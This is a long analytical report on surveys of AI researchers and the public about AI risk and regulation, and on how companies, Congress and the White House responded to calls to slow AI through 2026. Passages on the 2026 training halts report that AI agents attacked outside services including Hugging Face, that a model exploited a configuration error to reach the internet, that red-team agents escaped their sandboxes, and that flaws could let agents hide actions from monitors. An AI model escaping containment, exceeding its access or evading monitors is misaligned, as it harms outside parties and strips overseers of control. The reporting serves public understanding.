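In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". The question didn't specify whose concerns, and respondents were probably thinking mostly of the public. But researchers who assume that worried people don't understand AI may not expect many of their colleagues to be worried.

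*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) showed that researchers can be badly wrong about what their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, for their own opinions and for their guesses about what share of the field would agree with each statement. Of the 480 responses, 327 came from the target group of researchers with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of that group.

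Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but on average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. They may have overestimated support because those who held this view were prominent and confident. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues valued insights from linguistics and other fields.

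If researchers misjudge opinion about the pace of AI as badly as this, many who want slower progress might keep quiet because they wrongly think they are alone. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and assume, after a year of public statements with famous signatories, that most of the field wants to slow down. AI Impacts could check for either mistake by asking respondents to guess how their colleagues answered the question about speed. It already asks a similar question about how much respondents think they disagree with the typical AI researcher on when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. In 2023, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said a lot.

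The NLP survey also found that 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey ran in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the letters that brought such fears wide attention.

### What researchers think about automated AI research

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was in the 41–60% range in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI changed a great deal in those years.

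Respondents were more cautious on a related question. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, but an 80% chance of this happening within 30 years.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report much stronger concern. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees worried most often about power becoming concentrated and about progress speeding up out of public view. They disagreed about what to do, and some explained why a proposed remedy might be worse than the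 problem.

Interviews are good for learning why people hold a view, but agreement from 20 of 25 interviewees does not show that 80% of AI researchers agree. The interviewers chose a small number of prominent people, and researchers who don't take the subject seriously have little reason to spend an hour discussing it.

Cybernews's respondents, who answered a year later, were also worried. About 30% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. They disagreed about how far away such AI is. About 26% thought it already existed, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Some of this disagreement is probably about how to interpret the definition, which allowed for a small amount of human involvement, since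 people can differ on how much is small.

Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier AI companies were. AI Impacts' surveys probably include too few company researchers, so a more complete survey of the field would likely find somewhat more belief in an intelligence explosion.

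## Surveys of experts and the public on rules and institutions

In surveys, most experts and most Americans say they want stricter rules for AI, but neither group has much confidence in the US government or in AI companies.

### What experts wanted AI companies to do

In spring 2023, about a month after the pause letter, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). The experts rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average across all statements was 1.39.

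| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit powerful models before release | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Increase the computation in their largest training runs only gradually | 1.2 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
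| Treat internal use of a model much like a public release | 1.0 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 0.7 |
| Not release models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify rival companies before releasing powerful models | 0.4 |

Nearly all respondents wanted companies to check their models, but support was weaker for limits on how fast models improve. The statement that companies should avoid releasing models far ahead of the rest drew the most opposition, with about 16% disagreeing. Notifying rivals was the only practice without majority support. About 42% agreed with it, though many of the others were neutral or didn't know.

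The statement about pausing scored well, but it is much milder than the 2023 pause letter. It would require companies to stop only after finding something dangerous, and it doesn't define "sufficiently dangerous". The letter's signers wanted a pause regardless of test results. None of the 50 statements proposed a pause of a fixed length. Respondents from AI companies gave the statement 1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else. With so few respondents, that difference could easily be due to chance.

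The low rating for internal use looks more important than it did in 2023, because companies now use unreleased models to help develop their successors. Respondents could also suggest practices missing from the list, and one suggested that companies track and report how well their models can automate AI research. Chan and colleagues also proposed this in 2026.

Schuett and colleagues invited only 92 people, and 55% of them replied, a far higher rate than AI Impacts has achieved. The results therefore represent the invited group fairly well, but not AI researchers in general, because the organisers chose people with a record of work on AGI safety and governance. They also admit that they probably favoured people they knew. One respondent, Stuart Russell, had just signed the pause letter.

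The wording also made it easy to agree. For example, one statement recommended "appropriate safety restrictions", which few people would oppose. Schuett and colleagues suspect that more specific proposals would have had less support. They took many of the statements from what companies already did or planned to do, which may be why respondents from AI companies agreed more on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16).

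### Whom AI researchers trusted in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed a broader group, researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, in September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

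Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations both scored above 2 for trust. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers had more trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft than in other technology companies, and trusted Facebook least of the American companies. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military a score of 0.73.

In a similar 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, the public gave the US military 1.56 and the UN 1.06, the reverse of the researchers' ranking. The questions weren't identical, and the researchers' score for the UN includes answers from those in other countries, who may like the UN more than Americans do. But their score for the US military came only from researchers working in the United States, so nationality is a less likely explanation for the gap between the military's two scores.

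The researchers' trust in international organisations is encouraging for supporters of an international body on AI, but it is limited evidence. The question was about good intentions, not competence. The organisations that scored highest also had little influence over AI at the time, and people more easily trust an organisation that has never made an unpopular decision about their work.

Zhang and colleagues also asked about restricting publication. OpenAI had recently delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model because people might misuse it, and many researchers were debating the decision. In the survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before publishing. This is a mild request, since a lab could hold the discussion and publish anyway. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general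 description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model. On average, respondents thought that sharing models should be encouraged but not required.

Researchers also gave less importance than the public to reducing risks from US–China competition over AI. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average rating was 1.77, the lowest of 13 issues, while the public's was 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers may have thought the risks were real but that careful management by companies and governments wouldn't reduce them.

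These results are dated, because the researchers answered three years before ChatGPT's release and the companies they rated have changed a great deal since then. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics, so the survey may under-represent company researchers.

### Experts and the public on regulation

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and 5,410 American adults. It found that 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

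Confidence in companies was no higher. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same study, McClain and colleagues report that 55% of experts and 59% of the public lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, 60% of those at universities lacked this confidence, compared with 39% of those at private companies. These questions did not cover international organisations, so they don't show whether researchers still trust the UN as much as they did in 2019.

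About 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. But 56% of the experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Another 21% of the experts weren't sure, and fewer than a quarter worried more about too much regulation, so an expert's enthusiasm for AI doesn't reliably predict opposition to rules for it.

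Pew drew its experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, some of them about policy, ethics or social science. These experts may favor regulation more than researchers who only build models. Pew also had no reliable figures on the make-up of the field, so it could not adjust the results to match it.

When Pew surveyed the public again in February 2026, distrust of the government had risen to 67%, while distrust of companies was still 59%, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The partisan split changed much more than the overall figure. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, with a Republican in office, Democrats had become the more sceptical group, as Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026)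 shows. Many people probably answer this question with the current president in mind, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would trust a permanent regulator.

People want more rules despite their distrust. Nearly two-thirds of Americans said in a University of Pennsylvania survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and this was the majority view in both parties (Weingarten, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*, 2026). In October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

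Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry the most to regulate AI. In 2019, researchers had similar trust in scientific associations. But independent experts cannot fine a company or halt a training run unless a government gives them that power, and then someone has to appoint and pay them. It would be useful to know whether people still trust such experts after learning who appoints them.

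### How the choices on offer change the answer

Americans are more likely than AI researchers to say that AI is moving too fast. About a third of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey preferred slower progress, while 57–64% of Americans in two 2026 polls thought AI was moving too fast. However, the questions differed, and the researchers answered in 2024. The public's answers also depend heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer.

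| Poll | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, released October 2025 | Not developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Whether AI is moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly, with "not sure" as an option | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slowly, 15% not sure |
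| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | Slowing AI development or stopping it | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The institute's poll accompanied its superintelligence statement. According to Hardin, 73% of respondents supported robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark claimed in the same press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which counts anyone who was undecided or wanted only light regulation as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is much better evidence of support for the statement because it closely matches one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition, though it doesn't cover the other, public buy-in.

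The 64% figure also doesn't show how many people would support an outright ban, because some of those respondents may expect scientists to agree soon. The CBS poll suggests that few people want to stop AI altogether, although it was about AI in general. CBS ran it just after Amodei's September essay, when the idea of slowing down was prominent in the news.

Even a small difference in the answer options can look like a change in opinion. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57% saying "too fast" in March. Seven months later AP-NORC, a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, reported 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls provide no good evidence that concern grew, because leaving out the 15% who told Blue Rose they weren't sure raises the March share to 67% (57 out of 85).

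People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily dislike it. Blue Rose's respondents were slightly more often optimistic (44%) than pessimistic (41%) about AI's future development.

Competition with China affects the results even more. When Fox News made voters choose between caution and staying ahead, only two in ten chose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In the CBS poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*).

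Support for beating China thus ranges from about 20% to a majority, depending on the question. Many Americans apparently want both a slower pace and a lead over China. These wishes conflict if the United States slows down alone, but an agreement for both countries to slow down could satisfy them. None of these questions measured support for such an agreement, though many signers of the 2026 pacing statement wanted international coordination.

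### How much voters care

People can support a measure without caring enough about it to change their vote. In an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) concluded in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

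That seems fair if the mandate is only to do something. The exit poll is weak evidence that voters want to slow AI research, because NBC combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose for local reasons such as higher power bills. By one tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot contests about data centers, but blocking a data center in one town may just move it to another state.

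CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data center in their community, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one.

A voter can also call several issues major, so the 56% figure doesn't mean AI decided most people's votes. CBS's own exit poll found that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. Before the election, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Navigator's respondents increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still put it behind inflation and the economy. A politician could therefore disappoint the two-thirds who want more regulation and lose few votes, at least while most of them care more about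 prices.

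## What companies and national governments did after the calls

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the US commerce secretary suspend dangerous AI development. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that they had released on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Employees of AI companies published the pacing statement five days after the bill was introduced, so its publication did not prompt the bill.

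### Telling influence from coincidence

People tend to write open letters when something has alarmed them, and the same thing often alarms politicians and executives. The pause letter appeared within about two weeks of GPT-4's release, so if newspapers ran more stories about AI that spring, or legislators proposed more bills, it would be hard to tell whether the letter or the model was responsible.

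In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists all three as causes of the growing demand for government action.

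The best evidence that a letter had influence is a decision-maker citing it as a reason for acting. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. But politicians also quote experts to support things they already wanted to do, and the Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021.

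Matching wording is weaker evidence of influence. In August 2026, three weeks after the pacing statement, OpenAI explained a training halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company might have borrowed the word "pacing" from the statement, but Altman had told reporters that OpenAI helped shape the statement's language, so the word may have been its own.

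The timing of an action is useful mainly for ruling out a letter's influence on it, as with the FRONTIER Act. Timing can show that a letter caused an action only if nothing else that happened around then could explain it, which is rare in AI.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the 2023 letters feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in a year when politicians were discussing extinction in the White House and Downing Street, as *Big bang, low bar* describes.

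Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

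Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much each would matter. Those who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

Participants who read about existential risks did not reliably become less concerned about immediate harms. In the first study, they rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points. One result in the second study supported the critics: these readers thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third study found no such drop.

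This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures. Participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a committee has limited time, so discussing extinction leaves less of it for bias. Participants also read only five headlines, whereas politicians have been hearing about extinction for years.

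Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction had not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, and the paper predates the events of 2026. But its claim is compatible with the experiments, in which extinction headlines changed what people thought AI could do by about a quarter of a point. If the 2023 letters influenced governments, they probably did so mostly by reaching officials directly.

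### Companies after the 2023 letters

No major AI company agreed to the pause. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. OpenAI may therefore have been doing roughly what the signers asked for a while, although it had never accepted their request. Even if it trained no larger model that summer, that alone would not show that the call had succeeded.

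The companies adopted some milder measures. On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. That October, OpenAI reported that it had founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to develop shared safety standards. The signers of the pause letter had also wanted shared safety protocols, but they wanted companies to stop training while writing them. OpenAI carried on and released the image generator DALL-E 3 that autumn. The White House had sought the July commitments, and OpenAI wrote its October update for Britain's AI safety summit, so government pressure explains these measures at least as well as the letter does.

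OpenAI was also writing what became its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dealing with catastrophic risks as its models improved. The framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. It was part of OpenAI's reason for halting some training in August 2026. Policies from 2023 may therefore have mattered more than they first seemed to, though nobody has shown that the letters prompted them.

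Anthropic's policy went further, with a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One of the companies most worried about AI had thus become less willing to pause four months after the Future of Life Institute launched its superintelligence statement, while tens of thousands of people were asking for a prohibition. The signers of the pacing statement later also cited competition as the reason companies don't slow down alone.

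### The halts of 2026

Both companies then stopped some of their work within the year.

| | What stopped | What continued | Reason the company gave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | The July attack, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August |
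| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Security tests using AI agents | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller internal research | It wanted better security and alignment before training | Planned for January 2027, or later if safeguards fall short |

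(Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, it practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.)

OpenAI cited no letter when it explained the first halt. Altman had already said that the July incident forced the company to pause training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also links the halt to that incident, in which the agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. An attack on five outside services would be reason enough for most companies to stop and check their security, even if no one had signed a letter.

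The September halt is even easier to attribute to an incident. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

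OpenAI found several serious problems in 11 days, although opponents of the 2023 pause had doubted that people would learn much in six months. But it was looking for security holes, which are far easier to find and fix than a model's tendency to misbehave, and it did not find them all. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI announced the end of the halt on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had restarted, though a rival that had slowed down in response would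 have needed to know much sooner.

Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Unlike that pause, the November delay was not prompted by any incident or credible concern about one, according to Amodei. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

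The November delay is the halt most likely to have been influenced by the calls for slowing, because no incident explains it. But Amodei, who runs the company, had signed the pacing statement, and his own worries could have led to both his signature and the delay. In that case, the statement may not have influenced him at all.

Self-interest is another possible cause. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Michael Burry had suggested that warnings about AI were useful hype before such a sale. That doesn't explain Amodei's announcement well, because it came 11 days after the shares were listed. A reputation for caution might still help Anthropic with regulators and customers. But the company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related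 work, and was moving more than 100 others. That is a much bigger commitment than an essay, if outsiders can confirm that it happened.

Anthropic is also testing a short wait. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. During those days it can still use the model for safety and security research, once it has checked that internal use is safe. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long. Amodei could reasonably reply that Anthropic would fall behind if it alone waited 90 days after each model.

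Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic encourages other companies to race by racing towards superintelligence itself, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a six-week delay does little to make up for these problems.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's capability the same day, and these limits would change over time. They also wanted shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Unlike Amodei, they did not announce a new delay.

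### The US government in 2023

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that matched the pause letter more closely than any other US measure. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, share the results of safety tests and report the location of very large computing clusters. These requirements were a limited version of the system the letter's signers had asked for to track large pools of computing power.

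The order let companies train models of any size once they had reported them, so it did not slow anyone down. It is also unclear whether the letter led to the order, because researchers had proposed monitoring computing power before the letter, and ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue by the end of 2022. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued.

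Congress held several hearings in 2023, and some people who had signed the letters testified. But it passed no law to pause or license the training of advanced models.

### Trump's refusal to slow AI

The Trump administration had become more involved in AI safety by the summer of 2026. In early June the White House issued an executive order asking companies for early access to their models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The order came about eight weeks before the pacing statement. According to Axios, Anthropic's disclosure in April drew the administration into overseeing new models.

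After Amodei's September essay, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If strict rules would bankrupt the companies, self-interest, the motive Burry suspected, is a poor explanation for why they want those rules.

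Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The use of outside auditors resembles the first step of Amodei's plan. But Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, so the accord is evidence that he would accept more scrutiny of companies, but not that he would accept a slower pace.

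### Bills in Congress

Several bills from 2026 resemble what signers of the letters asked for. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to report safety incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is close to the conditional halt that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed in *Science* in 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would require companies to keep a way to shut down their systems.

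The July incident is the most obvious influence on some of the others. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited it when they announced their bill in September. The bill would have a federal agency write guidelines for monitoring and controlling AI agents.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar most closely matches the 2025 superintelligence statement. On 3 September they said it would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. Crowell & Moring describe the version the lawmakers later introduced as banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Neither version includes the statement's conditions for lifting a ban, which are scientific consensus and public support. Creating an agency is much easier than meeting either condition, so the pause could be fairly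 short.

The bill also illustrates the problem of definition that Dean Ball raised. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to accelerate AI research and development. METR estimates that Anthropic's models already do this. If that criterion alone were enough, the ban would apply to models that companies use today.

Few of these proposals had moved far by autumn. Eleven bills carrying most of Obernolte and Trahan's original draft cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the general alarm about AI by saying that legislation couldn't be rushed. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel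 (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but doubted that they would act quickly.

### Congress since the November elections

Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and will take control in January. Some of their new members want to go well beyond audits. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable ones. Representative-elect William Lawrence campaigned mainly against data centers and also called for a pause on AI development.

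Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, another term for automated AI research. This is the change that best fits the pacing statement, but the statement didn't specify any rules. The new requirements are much closer to Chan and colleagues' September proposal for reporting and auditing such research. Amodei's essays and the election may also have led to the change.

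The new version would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The original would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, including safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, for three years. People who wanted stricter rules had reason to oppose the original because it could have weakened existing rules. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

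More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. It is less clear who would lead on legislation. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

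Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 representatives and 56 senators, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A law that slows AI development therefore needs either Trump's consent or many Republican votes to override him. Disclosure and outside audits have better prospects. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported them.

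### Outcomes of the main calls

The table covers broad calls about AI research. The pacing statement and Amodei's essay are less than five months old, so their entries stop in early December 2026.

| Call | Request | What happened within a year | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI safe and beneficial | Musk gave $10 million for grants to carry out its proposals | Musk already had ties to the organisers |
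| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No company agreed; voluntary safety commitments; US reporting rules for large training runs | ChatGPT and GPT-4; earlier proposals to monitor computing power |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Political leaders discussed the risk, and von der Leyen quoted the statement | The pause letter; rapid progress in AI |
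| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | No US ban; Sanders and Casar proposed one; Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause | For the bill, the July 2026 incident and the coming election |
| Pacing statement, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Trump rejected a slowdown; Trahan began adding rules on self-improving AI to her bill | The July incident; Amodei's essays; the election |
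| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Slow capability gains and admit outside evaluators | OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too; Anthropic delayed pretraining | OpenAI's security failures; Amodei's control of Anthropic |

The strongest cases for the calls' influence are Musk's grants and OpenAI's promise on evaluators. Musk said what the money was for. Altman made his promise almost immediately in reply to Amodei, and it closely matched what Anthropic had just committed to. OpenAI's recent security failures may have made Altman more open to the idea, but they don't explain why he chose that particular measure that weekend. Amodei had an advantage over most people who sign letters because he could start by doing what he was asking of his rivals.

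## Letters and expert dialogues that ask for an international body

Some people who want AI research slowed or guided think that no company or country can do it alone. They have proposed an international body to assess, inspect, restrict or set standards for AI. It would be a permanent organisation made up of several states or recognised by them. The proposals differ most in whether the body would check companies or governments, and whether China would be a member from the start.

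### OpenAI's proposal for an inspection agency

On 22 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They thought that within ten years AI systems might exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't secretly making weapons.

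The new agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources, such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies released them. The three men hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical. Companies would start by voluntarily meeting some of the requirements the agency might later set, and individual countries could then impose them. The three didn't say which states would belong or what would happen to one that refused inspectors.

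They also suggested that everyone could agree, with the agency's backing, to limit how much frontier AI improves each year. This was a proposal for pacing, made three years before AI company employees signed the 2026 pacing statement, but it included no figure for the limit and no way to measure it. Altman and Brockman's call in November 2026 for limits on AI's capability was therefore less of a reversal than it might seem.

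Companies and open-source projects could still build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The agency would focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

The three thought that stopping the development of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are trying to build it. The same trend would make inspection harder. If a dangerous system needs an enormous data centre, inspectors can watch a few dozen sites, but if a much smaller one is enough ten years later, they may have to watch thousands. The argument against stopping therefore also applies in part to the proposed agency, although an agency that worked for only ten years could still be very useful.

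The nuclear agency also has an uneven record. Quartz noted that North Korea left the agency in 1994, and that in 2019 the agency's director general said budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

### The 2023 letter for an AI treaty

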